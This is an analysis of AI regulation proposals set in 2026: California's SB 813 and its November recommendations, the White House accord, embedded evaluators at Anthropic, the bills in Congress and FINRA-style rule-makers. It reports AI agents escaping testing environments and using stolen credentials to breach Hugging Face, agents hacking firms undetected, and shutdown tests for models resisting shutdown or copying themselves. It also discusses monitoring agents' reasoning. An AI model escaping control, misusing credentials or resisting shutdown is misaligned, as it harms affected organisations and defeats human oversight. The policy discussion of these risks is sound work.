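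The private regulators could pay market salaries and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. The government would still set broad standards, while the private regulators would do most of the work of gathering and judging information.

SB 813 provides for licensing verifiers but sets no outcome for them to achieve, so the agency cannot withdraw an approval because a verifier's clients missed a target. The bill also does not guarantee verifiers any customers.

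### Protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on regulating companies instead of models, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. A developer certified by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. Ball argues that courts decide what counts as reasonable care only after something has gone wrong, so developers cannot know in advance what courts will expect. Certification would give them rules they could follow, in exchange for accepting inspections. If the government withdrew a private body's licence, the body's clients would lose their protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid careless bodies.

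People harmed would lose their claim against the developer in the cases the certifier failed to prevent. In the worst disasters, the public may give up less than it seems, because a lawsuit cannot recover more than the company has. But for the same reason, a developer gains little from protection against those claims, so offering it gives the developer only a weak reason to accept strict rules on the worst dangers.

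SB 813 was initially close to Ball's version. The March 2025 draft gave developers immunity from civil claims over a certified model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The Attorney General would have approved the private certifiers. By May, the bill had replaced the immunity with a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

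The bill dropped the presumption when it replaced the Attorney General's role with a new state AI commission, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The change was in place by January 2026. That month, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) named the organisation Fathom as the bill's source.

Suppose a certified chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the injured user sues the developer. Under the March draft, the claim would have failed. The May draft created a presumption in the developer's favour, which the user could have overcome with evidence that the developer had been careless. People who sue for negligence normally need such evidence anyway, so the presumption may have done little to protect developers. The signed law gives certified developers neither immunity nor a presumption. If the developer had an audit that followed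 a standard identified under the law, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The signed text therefore neither requires developers to hire a verifier, as Hadfield and Clark propose, nor rewards them for doing so, as Ball proposes. Developers still have modest reasons to let outsiders examine their most valuable product. They might want to reassure business customers or an insurer, or use the verifier's work to meet other audit rules, since SB 813 directs the agency to avoid duplication where it can.

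### Would private regulators compete to be lenient?

Companies that can choose their regulator may choose the least demanding one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by withdrawing regulators' licences when results are bad, so their scheme depends on whether the government can see the results.

A private regulator's safety record is mostly not enough to tell whether it is strict or lenient about the rarest and worst harms. If a lenient regulator had five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be about 60% (0.99^50). The lenient regulator would therefore be more likely than not to finish the decade with a perfect record, and would look just like a strict one.

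Results are more useful for judging regulators where failures are common. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A government could set a target for the number of escapes and compare regulators against it. But companies would report most of the escapes themselves, so the regulator with the most honest clients might have the worst figures.

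The government would otherwise have to test the regulators' work directly. It could repeat some of their evaluations, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, or plant faults in copies of a model and count how many each regulator found. Either would need engineers, computing power and access to the models, all of which the government was short of. The state would still save money, because it would need to repeat only part of the work. If private evaluators kept ten people inside each of five developers, a state that repeated a fifth of their work would need about ten testers instead of fifty. At $250,000 a year each, the state would pay $2.5 million and the developers $12.5 million.

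A government that cannot recruit fifty skilled testers may be able to recruit ten, but those ten would have to be as skilled as the private evaluators they check. Otherwise they would miss the same problems.

The small number of developers is a separate problem. If three private regulators shared five developers, at least one would have a single client and would close if that client left. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies so that the work would continue, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR has donors, so a firm that relied on fees would probably feel this pressure more.

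The state would also hesitate to withdraw a licence if doing so left three of the five largest developers without a regulator. In Ball's version, all three would also lose their legal protection, which makes withdrawal a stronger threat but harder to carry out.

SB 813 covers any AI system, so a verifier could earn income from hospitals, banks and makers of children's toys, which would make it less dependent on each client. But checking hospital software does little to prepare a verifier to test whether a model can break into a computer network, and the verifiers with the right skills will probably still depend on the big developers for income. Skilled evaluators are already scarce, as the Illinois audit shows.

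### The November recommendations

Newsom asked for stronger rules nine days after he signed the voluntary ones. His order of 18 September cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It told the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and report on whether to place verification organisations inside every large frontier developer. The agency also had to consider requiring independent verification of the developers' safety frameworks, under standards that a verification organisation found adequate.

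The agency's 85-page report came out on 18 November. Hadfield was one of its four outside advisers, along with Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. The recommendations would change what each side does:

| Job | Laws signed in September | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
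| Setting the standard | Verifiers propose their own tests | The state sets binding minimum standards |
| Getting information | Verifiers see what the developer agrees to show | Verifiers get full access, and the state sees their findings unredacted |
| Judging it | A verifier, if the developer hires one | Compulsory verifiers, whom the state might assign |
| Acting on it | No new power over developers | The state can order an emergency shutdown |

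The state would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. Testing would continue through training, development and release. Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode that supports the plan, that the company would have to prove that it complied, and that if it could not, a court could make that proof a condition of further development.

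Every developer would need a shutdown plan that an independent evaluator had checked. The tests would include attempts by the model to resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. If danger were imminent and the company were not acting, the state could order the shutdown. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report most serious incidents, and would have to report any loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

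Companies would also report how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. Unlike a compute floor, a cap would limit the risky use without specifying where the rest of the computing power must go. It has the same problem with definitions as a floor. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research so that companies cannot escape the cap by relabelling it.

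The recommendations keep the compulsory verification in Hadfield and Clark's proposal but remove much of the competition between verifiers. If the state set the standards in detail and assigned the verifiers, a developer could no longer shop for a lenient one, but verifiers would have less reason to invent better methods or lower their prices. That seems a good trade, because competition for only five clients was unlikely to work well. Verifiers could still compete for licences and assignments, and the state could reward those that found the most planted faults, if it had the staff to plant them.

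The report suggests funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay their auditors. This may work against the other proposals, because it would make every extra test more expensive. If five developers each paid their auditors $5 million a year, a 10% surcharge would raise only $2.5 million. A levy on revenue would raise more and would not discourage testing.

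### How much the state would still have to do

Under the November plan, private verification would supplement the state's capacity but could not replace it. Private evaluators would do most of the testing, which needs the most people. The state would write the minimum standards, assess licence applicants, match evaluators to companies, read unredacted reports and decide when the evidence justified action.

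The shutdown power would demand the most of state officials. An evaluator inside the company might raise the alarm, but officials would have to decide within hours whether a danger was imminent and whether the company's own response was adequate. The Fable order showed how quickly a government can stop a model when it has no settled way of judging the threat. California would need a few people who could question both the evaluator and the developer at short notice. It would also need lawyers, since Wiblin expects companies to argue that such a law violates free speech and due process and reaches beyond the state's borders.

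State standards would give California something to enforce, which SB 813 does not. They would also need regular revision, so the agency would need staff who follow the technology closely. The recommendations would have the state draw on national and international standards, which would reduce the drafting, but state officials would still have to judge whether an outside standard is strict enough. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to do some of this work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) shows that the commission was still in the bill on 1 July, but the signed version dropped it and left the agency with a smaller set of duties.

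None of the recommendations is law. McNerney has proposed a bill that would establish safety standards and require evaluations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), and Newsom plans an order to let agencies start preparing before the legislature votes. Bills in Congress also use licensed private evaluators. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, has promised standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but his list left out the cap on AI research. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028.

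Compulsory testing would cost the state little to enact because developers would pay the evaluators. The agencies that oversee those evaluators need public money and months of hiring, so the legislature could easily require testing but underfund the agencies. Developers would then have to buy tests from private bodies that the government could not check.

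## The White House accord and the rival bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, while California was deciding how much outside checking to require, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised to bring in outside auditors, but no law requires them to. Several members of Congress want a law, and the proposals before them differ over who should control the auditors.

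The signing followed a summer in which AI systems broke into other companies' computers. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing ground. The agents used stolen credentials to get information for a task from the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

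### Four layers of checks

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord therefore covers all five developers that were above the state laws' thresholds in 2025. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

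Each company agreed to:

- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking and in biological and chemical threats
- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls as well
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

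In the pathogen case, the company's staff would test whether a model helps amateurs. The internal team would check that the staff ran the test properly, the auditor would check the whole arrangement, and the directors would hear if it failed. None of them has the job of deciding how much help is too much, so the company still sets its own standard.

The accord also leaves most of the auditor's job undefined. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, it sets no auditor qualifications, independence rules or test methods, and does not require the results to be published. The company chooses its auditor without government approval and presumably pays it, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial. The board committee has to make sure problems are fixed, but the accord does not specify whether a bad report should delay a release.

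Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty or penalty, and no agency supervises it. According to its closing lines, the steps might one day become law. In the meantime, existing law may give the promise some force. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, notes in *Slippery slop* that consumer protection law already bans unfair and deceptive practices. A company that advertised its outside auditor but never hired one might face a claim under that law, though a company that hired a lenient auditor probably would not.

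### The December deadlines

On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met with the companies and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Each is to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

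Under these dates, the biggest developers would have an auditor inside the company a year before Illinois requires one. But the companies will write the standards they are audited against, and they will hire the auditors up to a month before they have to settle those standards. The accord does not prohibit an auditor from helping to draft a company's standards in January and then certifying that the company meets them. California's AB 1405 will prohibit this for the audits it covers.

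Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force and has 120 days to report to Trump. Clayton expects AI rules to develop through dialogue, and points to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Both agencies can punish the firms they supervise. The task force's reported charter does raise the possibility of one legal duty, to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

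### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies had made a bolder promise before the accord. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge both how the company trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to the plan at once and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also give outside evaluators more access.

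Unlike bank supervisors, Amodei's evaluators need an invitation, and the terms of their access had to be negotiated. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks cited in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

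Under the terms announced on 15 October, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are off limits.

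The limit on design could matter because one of the best ways to catch a misbehaving agent is to read the reasoning it writes out as it works, and a design change could make that reasoning unreadable. An evaluator who cannot see the design might learn of such a change only after training had finished.

Most outsiders will get less than METR. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
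|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | Free, apart from redactions the evaluator can challenge |
| 3 | Like an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level, so for now Anthropic could stop it from publishing a bad finding. It is reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, the risk that worries lawmakers most. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

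These terms are still far stronger than the accord's, which don't require auditors to publish anything. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi approves of the commitment but thinks developers have not provided real employee-like access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissal to their contact with outside safety groups.

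Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak wrote that a manager said the firing was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, but did not explain what was wrong with it or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had complained of too much talk with outside safety organisations and implied a leak of company secrets, which Balesni denied. All three fired researchers had publicly voiced alarm about AI, and Korbak believed the real cause was months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

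OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It gave no details, saying it keeps employment matters private. It also said that it agreed with the researchers about preserving the ability to monitor models, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

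Neither account is easy to check, because OpenAI has not described the alleged breach and the researchers have only their memory of what managers told them. Both could be partly true, since someone whose job is to brief an evaluator could break a secrecy policy that does not fit the job. The researchers said the firings had frightened former colleagues, which would harm outside evaluation whatever the reason for them. METR's investigation had depended on access to OpenAI's internal records, and an evaluator needs staff who can explain such records.

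METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would make it harder for a company to punish an employee for a particular answer. A written list of what employees may tell evaluators would protect the company too. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators, but it could meet the accord's December deadline by hiring an accounting firm instead.

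### Who would control the outside specialists

The proposals in Congress would replace these private terms with legal ones. They differ most in how much say the government would have over the people doing the checking:

| Proposal | Who checks the developers | Who decides which checkers are fit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An outside auditor | The developer | In effect, but voluntary |
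| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Private verifiers | A federal centre, by licensing them | House bill, not law |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators | Nobody in advance, though they must register | Draft shared with members of Congress |
| Senate talks | Government auditors | The government, which employs them | Under discussion |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give the federal centre the most control over private verifiers. By licensing them, the centre could reject weak applicants and, if the law let it withdraw licences, drop a verifier that passed a dangerous model. It would need enough expertise to recognise such a model, which is doubtful given the existing centre's small budget. Licensing would also give political appointees a say in who may inspect the developers. After the Burns affair, an administration could plausibly refuse a licence to an evaluator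 it thought too close to Anthropic.

Anthropic's draft would leave that choice mostly to the market. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each developer and its models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Registration would identify the evaluators to the government without establishing their competence. The draft would require evaluators to report any imminent risk of a listed kind to the department within 72 hours, which California's SB 813 does not require.

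Acting on such a report would be difficult. Only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of a catastrophe as large as those the state laws describe, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator might take three days to report an imminent danger, and the department would still have to prepare its case.

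Anthropic has an interest in this arrangement. A court would probably have asked for more evidence than the Commerce Department gave for the Fable order. Companies have a fair claim to a hearing, but the draft requires it before any action, when delay could do the most harm.

Under the idea discussed in the Senate, government auditors would test the products themselves. This would avoid both the weak register and the developer's power to hire a lenient firm, but it would require the most from the government. The example of Britain's institute suggests that a state can hire such testers, but a country with more developers would need more of them than the American centre could pay for.

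Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control, Common Dreams reports. Enforcing a ban would still require testing whether a model had reached that point, so the sponsors would face the same question of who should do the testing.

### Anthropic's changing position

Anthropic has proposed three different arrangements in six months. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as slow. The framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay would have required outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have had to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months. A government agency could have blocked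 or withdrawn a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

The framework covered developers of very large models if they earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. The spending test would cover a laboratory with no revenue, which the Illinois law does not.

By October, the draft bill required the agency to get a judge's permission. On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation that would have government agencies or licensed third parties carry out mandatory tests, according to the Greek trade site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Under the outline, the government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed set limits without matching improvements in its safeguards. That is closer to the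 Obernolte–Trahan approach than to Anthropic's own draft.

The draft and the outline also conflict over state laws. The draft would override some state rules on outside evaluation and incident reporting, perhaps including parts of the Illinois audit. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would rewrite that clause after the draft leaked. Amodei's position is now the opposite of the bargain Dean Ball proposed. He wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits.

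### The case for the voluntary route

The best argument for the accord is speed, since the companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing it. The National Law Review adds that a duty to have sound controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules.

City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* concludes that nobody in government can or should work out what to regulate. It recommends self-regulation, arguing that this works when companies cooperate to head off stricter rules.

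*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a precedent. American reactor operators set it up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and experts from each company inspect the others' plants. The institute finds risks and spreads the lessons, but leaves binding rules and penalties to others. The article's writer, who sits on the institute's advisory board, credits it with making the industry safer and more profitable. AI companies would be reluctant to lend their best engineers or expose their secrets to competitors, but the writer thinks enough engineers care about the problem to staff a separate body that pays good salaries.

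The example is less encouraging than it looks for companies that want no regulator, because the institute's inspections supplement a federal commission that licenses American reactors and can shut them down. The contributor concedes that self-regulation works partly because companies fear that the government will intervene, and that the American government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly. The Fable order shows that the government can still act, but fear of another order gives companies little guidance on how to behave.

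Amodei (2026) also argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that companies can lead each other to improve their safety practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says that those companies then took much more interest in the practice. This seems plausible for practices that recruits can see from outside, but it would work less well for the quality of a confidential audit.

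### Replies to the voluntary route

Even Amodei does not think voluntary promises are enough. He writes in the same outline that one company breaking its commitments could put the public at risk. Anthropic's own conduct also shows the limits of acting alone. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, but Anthropic plans to try 14 days. A company that waits three months while its competitors do not may lose its lead, and a law would remove that disadvantage by making everyone wait.

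Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues for outside rules to make AI companies decide in the public interest in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026). This needs attention under the accord because its auditors check whether models behave "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. For example, a chatbot that keeps lonely teenagers talking for hours may be behaving as its designers intended.

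Another Brookings commentary, *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*, responds to a proposal from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for an American-led standards body. It calls the offer self-serving but worth accepting if governments make the standards binding and extend them to the companies' wider effects on the public.

Khan's evidence comes from the social media industry. From about 2018, Meta set up its own oversight schemes, which in Khan's view served mainly to hold off government scrutiny, and jury trials later revealed that the company had been hiding evidence of serious harm to children. Khan wants mandatory testing and independent supervision by government. Khan's claim that Amodei proposed letting the companies police themselves is less fair, since the September essay also asked governments to require embedded evaluators everywhere.

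Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, raises a narrower objection in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*. She asks who would select the embedded evaluators. So far, the company decides both who comes in and how much they see.

### Government as the backstop

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has a detailed proposal for using private verifiers while keeping the government in control. In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal regulator sets minimum standards for developers' safety plans, and the government "alone imposes every binding consequence". Private verifiers could examine a developer and report their findings, but could not fine it, approve its plan or stop its model.

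ARI would let the government delegate checks on whether a company follows its safety plan to private verifiers, once enough good ones exist. The government would always judge for itself whether the plan is good enough. Illinois requires only a check that companies follow their plans. California's November recommendations would add state standards, making it possible to judge the plans themselves.

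ARI sees no healthy market for verifiers yet, so the government would begin by doing all the work. Private verifiers would come in gradually, one type of risk at a time. Suppose the law covered five developers, each with the five types of risk on ARI's list:

| Phase | Who examines each developer for each risk | Government reviews | Private reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government | 25 | 0 |
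| 2 | The government and a verifier the developer picks | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | A verifier the developer picks and one the government assigns | A share of the total | Up to 50 |

The second phase does not reduce the government's workload, since officials still conduct all 25 reviews, but it would let them compare a private verifier's work with their own before relying on it. In the third phase, if the verifiers that developers chose kept finding fewer problems than the assigned ones, the regulator would have grounds to suspect the leniency that the Gujarat trial exposed.

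ARI argues that government can build the expertise but probably cannot keep up with the number of examinations, so private verifiers are also needed. This is a more hopeful view of government hiring than the one behind the accord. It depends on Congress providing dedicated money and on special pay rules like those of the national laboratories. The first phase could not start until both were in place, and ARI's plan has no private alternative in the meantime.

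In an emergency, ARI would let named senior officials halt a model before going to court, while Anthropic's draft would have them go to court first. ARI's halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Had that rule applied to Fable, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a judge for more time by 15 June, with substantial evidence of severe harm.

The plan still gives a great deal of power to an administration that ARI accuses of regularly preventing model releases on unspecified criteria. To limit that power, ARI would require published standards, written conditions and quick court review. These limits would work better against an overzealous regulator than an idle one, because a judge could lift an unjustified order within days, but nobody under the plan could make the government examine a developer it preferred to leave alone.

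## An industry-funded rule-maker on the model of US stockbroking

Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes that Congress require frontier developers to join and fund a private self-regulatory organisation supervised by a government agency. Its rules could set a minimum share of revenue to be spent on safety and require red-teaming and outside audits. Thomas, then a Harvard law student, based the design on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

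In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a similar body. Days later, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026), Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for one. The accord that the companies signed in September did not create such a body.

### How FINRA works

Every American brokerage firm and registered broker must belong to FINRA, a private non-profit organisation, to trade securities. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) reports about 3,200 member firms with 630,000 registered people. FINRA's rules cover, for example, how firms treat customers, supervise staff and keep records.

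The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. Major changes go out for public comment first and often take a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

FINRA also enforces the rules. In 2025 it barred 187 people from the industry, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. Anyone it punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

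Thomas puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, $1.22 billion in planned operating expenses. Most of the money comes from fees based on each firm's revenue, trading and number of brokers. FINRA's budget assumes no income from fines, so it doesn't need to find violations to pay its staff.

### A model that crosses a biological-risk threshold

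Thomas proposes that Congress create a supervising agency and require AI companies above certain levels of compute, revenue or research spending to join an industry-funded rule-maker. The agency would appoint the Frontier Model Forum as the rule-maker, an association that already includes every major developer except xAI.

In Thomas's example, a developer's new model scores above a set level on the Forum's test of biological risk. Before release, the developer must submit the results of further tests that the Forum specifies. If the results are inadequate, the Forum can require better safeguards or block the release. If the developer releases the model without finishing the process, the Forum can suspend it and impose fines that carry the force of federal law. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could sue to suspend the model, provided Congress gave the agency that power.

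The Forum would therefore do all four of a regulator's jobs. The Illinois audit covers far less, and each company decides what test result counts as a warning. Under Thomas's plan, the same threshold would apply to every developer, and none could raise its own shortly before a release.

The first test is the weak point, because if the developer ran it and prompted the model badly, the score would stay low and the further tests would never begin. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), a follow-up published in July, assigns testing and auditing to the body's own staff and extends the rules to models that a developer uses only internally. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, also wants the body to develop tests that developers haven't seen, so that they cannot train their models to pass. But he would start with voluntary testing up to 30 days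 before release and make it compulsory once the tests had proved reliable. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio replied that a voluntary scheme needs a clear and precise plan for becoming mandatory.

Thomas mentions the spending floor only in a list of possible rules, without giving a percentage or defining safety work. A self-regulatory organisation might define it better than a statute would. Engineers on loan from the developers would help write the rules, and they know which projects mainly improve the product. The organisation could also tighten the definition when companies found a way round it. But the engineers' employers would all gain from a loose definition.

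Thomas's April article proposes letting small changes, such as an updated benchmark, take effect at once. The July version requires the supervisor to approve every new rule, because American courts do not let private bodies make binding rules without government approval. That is legally safer, but the body could then adopt rules only as fast as the supervisor approved them.

### Paying market wages

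FINRA aims to pay competitive salaries, which it can do because it is funded by fees and exempt from government pay scales. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that price, the American testing centre's whole budget would pay for ten engineers.

A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the new body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum charge as a percentage of spending on compute. Anthropic has recently spent nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, so a charge of 0.25% would raise about $100 million a year from Anthropic alone. That would pay for 100 engineers, not counting the computing their tests would need.

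This levy has a built-in minimum, which protects the regulator's budget but not the companies' own safety work. Thomas also likes it because it spreads the funding beyond the developers, so no one company has much leverage. It does this only partly, since Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

Thomas concedes that Congress could let a government agency charge fees and pay $1 million salaries, but says Congress never has. Britain's institute has hired well while paying much less, so market wages seem useful but not essential.

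### Why the companies cannot simply agree on a floor

A developer that spends an extra $1 billion on safety has $1 billion less for its next model. It would not fall behind if all its competitors spent the same share, but the companies could not easily agree to this privately, because American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that restrain competition.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the case rests largely on the events of 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and Sam Altman,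 Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They oppose rivals agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

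Subscribers suing the companies would have to show that public replies to an essay amounted to an agreement, which may be difficult. A signed promise to spend a tenth of revenue on safety would be much easier to prove, and subscribers could argue that it was an agreement to put less money into better models. A good motive might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

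The companies disagree about how much protection from antitrust law they need. In his essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Both could be right, because OpenAI can admit outside evaluators on its own, while a common spending floor needs commitments from several companies. Even Amodei's waiver might not cover such commitments, since it would protect conversations.

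FINRA can set common standards for competitors because Congress wrote the arrangement into law, and Thomas wants the same for AI. As a stopgap, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor an agreement exempt from antitrust claims, though companies could refuse to join. Antitrust protection would matter even more for Hassabis's version, which could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

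### An independent standards board

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would model an AI rule-maker on the one for accounting rather than the one for stockbroking. He starts from *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the president can fire a federal trade commissioner over policy despite a law limiting such removals. According to Lawfare, this rules out an AI agency led by commissioners whom the president cannot fire at will.

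Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that every current plan for a regulator, including the Treasury's plan for an AI version of FINRA, ends with an official who works for the president. President Trump had just posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Gadinis also thinks that companies already have many of the necessary procedures. Developers publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models before release. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But nobody independent checks that companies follow these procedures, and Gadinis doubts that a company's own structure can provide that oversight, since OpenAI's non-profit board failed as a check on its chief executive.

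The proposed remedy is a written standard and a group of auditors who check companies against it. Accountants' professional bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973. For its first 25 years it was what Gadinis calls a club, and the SEC refused to recognise its rules until the committee changed. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. Its full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators from several countries has had the power to veto appointments to the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

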